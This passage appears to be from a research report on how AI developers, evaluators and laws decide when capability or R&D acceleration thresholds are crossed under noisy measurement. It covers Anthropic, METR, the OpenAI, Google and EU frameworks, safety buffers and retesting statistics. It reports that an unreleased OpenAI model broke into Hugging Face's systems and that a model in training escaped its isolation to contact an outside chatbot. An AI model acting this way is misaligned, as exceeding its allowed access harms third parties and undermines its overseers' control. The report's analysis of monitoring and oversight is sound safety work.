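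On 26 October, Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which warned investors that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Zinner found that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add that this had already happened, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

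The second report assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. On AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Using this and evidence it could not publish, METR judged overall that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Brinsa notes that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment had limited METR's judgement to well-specified tasks.

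| Date in 2026 | Basis | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | Less than 2 |
| August | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private report | 1.97 |
| Late September | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, as cited by Mowshowitz | At least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR's analysis of AECI, including internal models | About 1.9 |
| 5 November | METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

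METR's interval is too wide to distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2. If the interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 48% chance that the true speed-up was at least 2. A monitor who wanted to be 95% sure of a doubling would have had to wait for an estimate of about 2.8 or 3. A two-year trailing slope would have helped even less, because if the pace doubled in October 2025, the slope would have shown a speed-up of about 1.3 in mid-July 2026 and about 1.6 in November.

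Anthropic relied on a forecast instead of waiting for a clearer measurement. In its second amendment, on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not because of what it had observed from current models. The amendment came about 13 months after METR's split date and five days after METR's reports. Deciding on a forecast was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, because another few months of data could have settled little. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

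### A model below the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the second amendment. In the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible because they concern different ways of meeting the threshold. The first, replacing the whole research staff, depends on what a single model can do, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to it. The second depends on the pace of improvement from one model to the next, which Anthropic can expect to double even if none of its current models has caused the doubling.

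However, several of the policy's commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, it is unclear which model those commitments cover. The 10 November amendment also removed a sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

### A jump or faster progress?

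If Anthropic's models made one large jump in 2026 and otherwise improved at the old pace, a line fitted to the year's readings would still show faster progress. Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. Anthropic placed it 5.8 AECI points above the trend of its earlier leading models, a lead of about five months at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, was about one point above that trend, which suggests that part of Mythos Preview's lead came from its size rather than from faster research.

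Mowshowitz argues that a jump alone could explain the scores of the released models but not those of the internal ones. But dprkay noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as released models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress, so these two models add little evidence of acceleration.

A combination of the two explanations is harder to rule out. For example, dprkay's jump at Mythos could have been followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. METR's figures imply an old pace of about 15 points a year. At that pace, a jump of less than 3 points halfway through the year would be enough to make a 1.63-fold speed-up look like a 1.9-fold one.

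The distinction matters for the threshold, because a single jump gives no reason to expect further acceleration, which is the third condition.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had been "a key factor" in keeping progress fast since then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR similarly concluded that several causes may have started the acceleration, but that AI was probably the main reason it was still going on. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

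Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Nostalgebraist suggests the main alternative, that large-scale reinforcement learning took effect later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

The cause of a speed-up also affects the earlier pace that Anthropic has to compare it with. If other factors produced a faster pace that lasted for three model generations before AI contributed much, that pace becomes the standard and the threshold moves further away. If AI was already helping before October 2025, the threshold moves closer. For example, if AI had added 10% to the earlier pace, a measured speed-up of 1.9 times would be about 2.1 times compared with progress without AI. The comparison therefore depends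 on which earlier period METR chose, and accounts of that differ. Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, and Cotra as the twelve months before October 2025.

Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and that its researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. In the policy's own example, better algorithms supply half of normal progress and more computing power supplies the other half. To double overall progress without adding computing power any faster, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year instead of threefold, which is three times the normal pace because 27 is 3³. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the normal pace.

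Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, the two matter equally, and the pace of improvement grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

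Anthropic's staff informally report that they work about 12 times as fast with internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But such reports are hard to calibrate, as METR had warned in May. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before, and said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. Cotra's simple model assumes that computing power and algorithms contribute equally to progress. Under that assumption, researchers who work nine times as fast double overall progress, while those who work four times as fast raise it only by half, and self-reports are too imprecise to tell these two cases apart.

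People's expectations also affected how they read the new evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's result and changed his forecasts less.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and internal models, and let it interview staff. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. It also says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

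Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, because details of what made Anthropic faster could also speed up its rivals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the August report with disclosing a lot of information that the company could have withheld, some of it alarming. Mowshowitz writes that fewer redactions to METR's assessment would have been better, but that Anthropic deserves praise for allowing the investigation at all. He also suggests that Congress obtain the full version.

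The redactions are a bigger problem for a decision based on forecasts than for one based on scores. METR could examine the past readings and publish a ratio and an interval, but it could not share Anthropic's forecasts of how future models would perform. As Zinner points out, the prospectus does not name those models or give the size or date of the acceleration that Anthropic expects. Without a size and a date, outsiders cannot later tell whether the alarm was false or estimate how often such forecasts are wrong.

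### What follows from meeting the threshold

Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop AI development. Anthropic plans to do ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers, and to check systematically how Claude behaves, partly by examining its inner workings. It also plans to log all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Its own testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Risk reports on this work will be subject to review by at least one outside party.

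Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal its models, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

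The policy commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed under two conditions. The first is that Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't yet match them. The first condition is hard to meet while OpenAI's best models are about as capable as Anthropic's. The second depends on what other companies do and how much of it they reveal. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

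The threshold's firm consequences are mainly security work, monitoring and reporting, so a false alarm would disrupt Anthropic much less than if the threshold triggered an automatic pause. That is a good reason to act on a forecast instead of waiting for proof, but it also limits how much safety an early alarm can provide. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision and said further reports would follow.

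## How do other safety frameworks and laws decide when to test and when to act?

Anthropic could act on a forecast because its acceleration threshold concerns the company's overall pace. Most other thresholds concern what a single model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and developers check them by testing models at certain times. A rule for such a threshold has to specify what prompts a test, what result counts as crossing the threshold, whether further evidence has to confirm that result, and what the developer does in the meantime. The frameworks and laws that applied in December 2026 are fairly specific about what prompts a test but contain almost nothing on noisy readings, so a small group inside each company usually decides whether a surprising result is real.

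### Fixed testing intervals

The first frameworks set fixed testing intervals, mostly measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. A developer whose methods become twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without buying new chips.

Anthropic set such intervals in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) and in its October 2024 revision. OpenAI did so in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), and Google DeepMind in its first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024). The last column of the table converts growth in effective compute into time, assuming ninefold growth per year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year.

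| Framework | Growth in effective compute between tests | Time between tests | Time that growth takes at ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | None set | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 9.8 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4-fold | 6 months of fine-tuning and better elicitation | 7.6 months |

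OpenAI also planned to test after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

A testing interval measured in effective compute gets shorter in calendar time when progress speeds up. If growth rose to 81-fold a year, every time in the last column would halve, whereas a three-month interval would stay the same and models would improve twice as much between tests. But someone has to estimate effective compute, and a developer who inferred it from pretraining loss would have seen almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3. The time limits guarded against gains that don't show up in pretraining loss, because they required a test even if effective compute had not grown.

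None of these intervals is still in use. Anthropic's current policy relies on periodic risk reports, such as those of February and August 2026. OpenAI and Google now tie most tests to events, especially the release of a new model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of a dozen companies, found that nine have a rule on testing frequency and eight have conditions for halting development.

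Testing before release suits dangers that begin with release, such as misuse by customers. It can come too late if a company's staff use a strong model for months before release, or if the model is dangerous during training.

### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each of these dangers has a High threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also calls for them during development. OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release, and major new AI agents even if only its staff will use them. It also tests existing models after significant changes, such as letting customers finetune them. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI also tests a version during development.

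The list also includes updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability." Someone has to measure an update to know that it belongs on the list, so this rule depends on routine measurements that the framework does not specify.

OpenAI starts testing with automated evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or request a deep dive, which may include attacks by expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

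The group can therefore accept a single set of results without a second test. It can also end the inquiry if the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds. This makes a false negative more serious than a false positive, because a deep dive can correct a false positive but may never take place after a false negative. If the automated tests flagged 80% of the models that are really over the threshold, and deep dives confirmed 90% of those, OpenAI would find only 72% of them. Lowering the indicative thresholds until the automated tests flagged 98% would raise this to 88%, but would also lead to more deep dives on harmless models.

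In the framework, OpenAI says it aims for tests with high precision (the share of alarms that are real) and high recall (the share of real crossings that cause an alarm). It sets no minimum for either, and no rule for averaging results or repeating tests. It does treat any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which sensibly allows for one systematic error.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has two indicators, and either is enough to meet it. The lagging indicator requires a result to last. A model must bring about a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The leading indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator therefore need not delay the decision if somebody recognises the leading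 one in time.

OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

### Changes after the summer of 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this partly to a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies safeguards only above a certain capability fails in this way when the estimate of a model's capability is too low. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest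 model before Astra. The monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and they add about 20% to the computing cost.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on these guidelines. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

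The veto works in the opposite way to a repeated-measurement rule, because a single objection is enough to stop a run. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw. There is a 94% chance that at least one of them stops the run, but only a 22% chance if all three have to object. If each also objects to a safe run 10% of the time, single vetoes would stop 27% of safe runs. The three leaders would read the same documents, so their judgements would be less independent and having several reviewers would help less.

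OpenAI extended this approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release. This adds a test before staff use, the stage at which the model first gains access to the internet and OpenAI's own code.

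Some of the new rules also cover what happens when nobody responds or a control system fails. According to 卜, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's frontier research models stop producing output if the central control system fails. These rules concern a model's behaviour rather than its score on an indicator, but a capability monitor could similarly trigger a pause when a reading is missing.

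### Demonstrating a danger or ruling it out

OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence while it was developing Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent, including in training.

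Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known security flaws. Because the model might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

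OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing this finding, but restricted access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed development but never fully stopped it. It says it delayed parts of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Outsiders can't easily check whether that met the requirement, because the framework leaves those safeguards to be specified later.

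Anthropic had taken the same approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The alternative is to act only once tests have demonstrated the danger. Noise affects the two rules in opposite ways. Suppose a model is dangerous at 110 points and a reading has a typical random error of 3 points. With 95% confidence, a single reading demonstrates the danger only above about 115 and rules it out only below about 105. The table gives the chance that a developer acts after one reading.

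| True level of the model | Acts if danger must be demonstrated | Acts unless danger can be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | Almost never | 36% |
| 107 | 0.4% | 74% |
| 110 (dangerous) | 5% | 95% |
| 113 | 26% | 99.6% |
| 116 | 64% | Almost always |

The uncertain range is 9.9 points wide, which a model line takes eight and a half months to cross at the Epoch Capabilities Index's recent pace of 14 points a year. More noise widens the range, so a developer who has to demonstrate danger before acting will act later, and one who has to act unless danger is ruled out will act sooner.

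The burden of proof also affects whether developers benefit from good measurement. A company that wants to avoid costly safeguards benefits from small, noisy tests if safeguards are required only once danger has been demonstrated. If it must rule out danger instead, it has a reason to pay for better tests, because only precise results can show that a model well below the threshold doesn't need the safeguards.

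Taking time to confirm is much less risky under the second rule. Astra was already running under stricter controls during the 25 days OpenAI spent gathering more evidence. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, a model able to break out of a protected browser would have run without those controls during that time.

Requiring several results in a row delays an alarm when the results have to show danger, but it makes a false all-clear less likely when they have to show safety. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common first step, in which developers check whether a new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks than an older model they judged safe. Suppose the new model is actually more capable, by as much as the typical error of one reading. It would still score lower on a single benchmark 24% of the time. On three benchmarks with independent errors, it would score lower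 on all three only 1.4% of the time.

Ruling out a danger protects against random error but not against poor elicitation. If every test underestimates a model by 10 points, developers with precise readings will confidently rule out a danger that is present. The rule also becomes less useful as tests saturate. A model that scores 100% might be just above the test's limit or far above it, so the score can't rule anything out. If developers then apply the strictest safeguards to every new model, those safeguards will no longer distinguish the dangerous models from the rest. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by building a harder test, which took time and expert work.

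### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, leaves a wider gap between an alarm and the dangerous level. It calls the dangerous levels Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are the minimum abilities that would let a model cause severe harm in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels below some CCLs for significant but less severe risks.

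Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, although it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it checks general benchmarks and other characteristics after each round of post-training, and may add short automated versions of its danger tests. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has become materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk.

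For each critical capability level (CCL), Google sets an alert threshold that should be triggered if a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. No other company framework states the purpose of a safety buffer as clearly. The alert has to come early enough to cover the progress that Google would not see between tests. But the framework doesn't specify the size of the buffer or a maximum time between tests, so outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is large enough to cover that progress.

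A model can trigger an alert without having crossed the CCL. After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

Raising the threshold is reasonable if it turns out to have been too low, because constant alerts are useless. But raising it could also dismiss a correct early warning. The framework has no rule on averaging, sets no number of repeated tests, and doesn't require new evidence before the threshold changes. Publishing each change with its reasons would let outsiders see how often an alert leads to a higher threshold instead of new safeguards.

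Google may also test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress has made the buffer too small. To do this, it must notice the faster progress in time, which is hard with a slope fitted to two years of readings.

### How large a safety buffer must be

The necessary size follows from the time between tests and the speed of progress. If time horizons double every four months and tests are six months apart, the trend alone multiplies the time horizon between two tests by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. A buffer also has to cover the time needed to confirm a result and respond, a possible jump, and the chance that the last reading was too low. The total is

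B = 2^((t + r)/d) × J × E

where t is the time between tests, r the time to confirm and respond, d the doubling time, J the factor for the largest plausible jump, and E the factor by which a reading may underestimate the model.

Response times have ranged from hours to weeks. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm Astra's abilities, even though it already had safeguards to build on. Stopping a single training run is much quicker, but people still account for most of the delay. In September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI model in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started to check three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work until two and a half hours had passed. It can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this does not shorten the time people take to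 decide.

Suppose that a model would be dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, and that confirming and responding takes two months. The jump in the table is the same size as the one that came with reasoning models, which was worth almost nine months of progress on the Epoch index. If the time horizon doubles every four months, nine months of progress multiplies it by 4.8. The error in the table is a factor of 2, which is METR's uncertainty.

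| What the buffer covers | Total factor | Highest safe alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trend between tests | 2.8 | 57 hours |
| Also two months to confirm and respond | 4 | 40 hours |
| Also a jump worth nine months | 19 | 8.4 hours |
| Also a reading that is too low by half | 38 | 4.2 hours |

The full buffer equals 21 months of progress. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours in February 2026, so that model would already have set off the alert at 8.4 hours. The last row is pessimistic because a large jump and a large error seldom occur together. If the two are independent and are combined as random errors usually are, the total factor falls from 38 to about 22, which puts the alert at 7.3 hours.

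More frequent tests help only to a limited extent. With monthly tests and a two-week response, the part of the buffer that covers the trend shrinks from 4 to 1.3, but the parts that cover the jump and the error stay the same, so the alert threshold could rise only from 4.2 hours to 13. To raise it further, a developer would need better tests, or evidence from inside training that a large jump is less likely.

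A developer who waits for the next scheduled test to confirm an alert needs a much larger buffer. The response then takes at least six months instead of two. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 8 instead of 4, so the alert threshold has to be half as high. Repeating the test immediately avoids most of this increase. Faster growth can also use up the buffer. If the doubling time falls from four months to two and nobody notices, the time horizon grows by a factor of 16 instead of 4 over the same eight months.

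### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) comes closer to a continuous testing schedule than any of the company frameworks.

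Signatories carry out lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and must justify them, whether they are dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model and with what tools. The lighter tests do not have to meet the scientific standards of full evaluations. A worrying result should lead to a deeper or broader assessment. The developer must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the European market, and again if it has reason to think its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

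artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers record all this in a report, which they submit before release and update as risks change. Under OpenAI's version of these rules, the company reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months is also the interval at which the trend alone multiplies time horizons by 2.8, so the trigger points in between have to catch faster changes.

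A model crosses a threshold when it reaches a risk tier, which has to be measurable and based on capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the tiers and the acceptable risk in advance. This prevents them from quietly relaxing either one when a model they want to release lands in too high a tier, but they can still choose lenient tiers from the start.

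The Code handles noise through the safety margin that signatories must apply when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, and safeguards that may fail. These are close to the terms in the buffer formula, but the Code gives no numbers for them. For full evaluations, it lists adequate sample size, statistical significance and statistical power among the signs of a sound test. It has no rule for smoothing an indicator and does not require a second positive test before a developer acts.

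The burden of proof mostly lies with the developer. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they have determined its risks are acceptable. They must also often use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A noisy result should therefore lead to more caution. The amount of extra caution depends on the margin, which the developer sets and the EU's AI Office can question.

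### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, how they assess models against those thresholds, and how they decide whether safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves.

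SB 53 does not set the thresholds, the tests or the safety buffer. It also has no rule for noise, smoothing or repetition, and it does not specify whether developers must demonstrate a danger or rule it out. If a company's published framework required three positive tests in a row, the law would hold the company to that rule, including the resulting delay. The company would also decide what happens during that delay.

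Two reporting deadlines do not depend on the company's own thresholds. A large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. It also has to send California's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The second duty matters most for capability jumps, because it covers models the public has never seen.

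Operations are much easier to count than capabilities are to measure, so there is little noise in checking a model against the 10²⁶ threshold. But the capability that 10²⁶ operations can produce rises as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer can build an equally capable model a year later with a third of the computing power and stay below the threshold. The law partly allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

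In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. It covers released models, and internal models only in some cases, in connection with the risk that they get around human oversight. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and as going beyond current law. A capability jump in an unreleased model therefore falls mainly under the company's voluntary rules.

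New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them decide how to treat noisy readings. The main difference is how quickly developers must report a serious safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours, while California normally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These deadlines start only after something has gone wrong, and neither law counts a rise in an indicator as an incident.

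*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that future laws also require testing and auditing, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. To enforce a speed limit, regulators would need an indicator of how fast AI is improving and rules for handling noisy readings. Present laws have no such rules.

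## How can a monitor be steady and still react quickly?

A rule for noisy readings can require different amounts of evidence for different decisions. Watching a model more closely for two weeks is much less disruptive than cancelling its release, so it needs less evidence. One positive test can trigger a minor, temporary safeguard, and the result of an immediate second test can be used to decide whether to take lasting action.

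### How likely a jump must be before acting

Let p be the probability that a jump has happened, C_f the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_m the cost of failing to act on a real jump. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_f, because the effort is wasted if there was no jump. Waiting has an expected cost of pC_m. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. C_m should include only harm that acting would have prevented, so a safeguard that prevents no harm is never worth using.

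The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer developed it to find how probable a disease must be before treatment is the better choice (*The threshold model revisited*). For example, doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

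Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has made a dangerous jump. The test detects 80% of real jumps and gives a false positive 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have jumped and 40 of them test positive, along with about 48 of the other 950. A positive result therefore means a 46% chance of a real jump. Further independent tests change that figure as follows:

| Results so far | Probability of a real jump |
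|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% |
| Positive | 46% |
| Positive, positive | 93% |
| Positive, negative | 15% |
| Positive, negative, positive | 74% |
| Positive, negative, negative | 4% |

One positive is more than enough to justify a temporary safeguard with a 10% threshold. It is not quite enough for a lasting measure if taking that measure by mistake would do as much harm as a miss, because the threshold is then 50%. Two positives are enough for both.

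After one positive and one negative, the probability is still 15%, so the temporary safeguard should stay until a third test. A rule that requires several positives in a row would have reset its count to zero after the negative.

Doctors can also test further before they treat. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defines the treatment threshold as the probability at which a doctor is indifferent between testing further and treating. A monitor can often restrict access to a model and test it at the same time, because the restriction does not interfere with testing.

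### Repeating the test at once

If a test takes one or two weeks, repeating it immediately instead of next quarter gives a second result more than two months sooner. But the 93% figure holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. If a false positive on the first test raises the chance of another on the second from 5% to 50%, the probability that the jump is real after two positives is only 57%.

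For scores, the effect of shared errors follows from a short formula. If single readings have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the mean of n readings has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More readings shrink the second term but not the first. The table compares the typical error of the mean with that of one reading.

| Number of readings | ρ = 0.74 | ρ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
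| 2 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 36 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Both correlations come from real tests. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, because models either always solved or always failed about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. The researchers used a setting that makes answers fairly predictable, and expect repetition to help more at settings where answers vary more.

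The low correlation applies to a different problem, comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions, which cancels much of the error from the choice of questions. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the remaining question-choice error was about a sixth of the run-to-run error, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03. Finished models differ more from one another. On one mathematics test, their remaining question-choice error was typically less than half the run-to-run error, so enough repetition would still cut the total error by more than half.

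So repetition helps a lot in deciding whether a model is better than its predecessor, as long as the monitor runs both on the same tasks. It helps much less in estimating how the model would do on other tasks.

Environmental regulators have a similar problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* (2009) for monitoring groundwater near waste sites combines statistical limits with retests. It warns against treating duplicates from the same well or laboratory sample as independent. *Resampling*, an informal online guide, therefore advises waiting before taking the second sample, but taking it before the next scheduled round. Waiting makes groundwater samples more independent because the water moves. A finished AI model does not change between tests, so making a retest more independent requires changing the test rather than waiting.

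### What a different test or tester adds

Some errors remain no matter how many times a test is repeated. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings, and more runs would only have made its 55% estimate more precise.

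Scaffolds can matter even more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on a programming benchmark changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% or 55.4% on a harder benchmark, depending on the scaffold. Faults in the service that runs a model can also change its score. Epoch AI found companies that returned empty or cut-off answers, and repeating the test through the same company could repeat the fault.

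The set-up does not always matter this much. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the average effect of each scaffold was at most 0.7 points, about as much as scores changed when the test was rerun. A monitor can check how much the set-up matters by trying two scaffolds on older models before an alarm sounds.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how reliably 22 benchmarks rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75.

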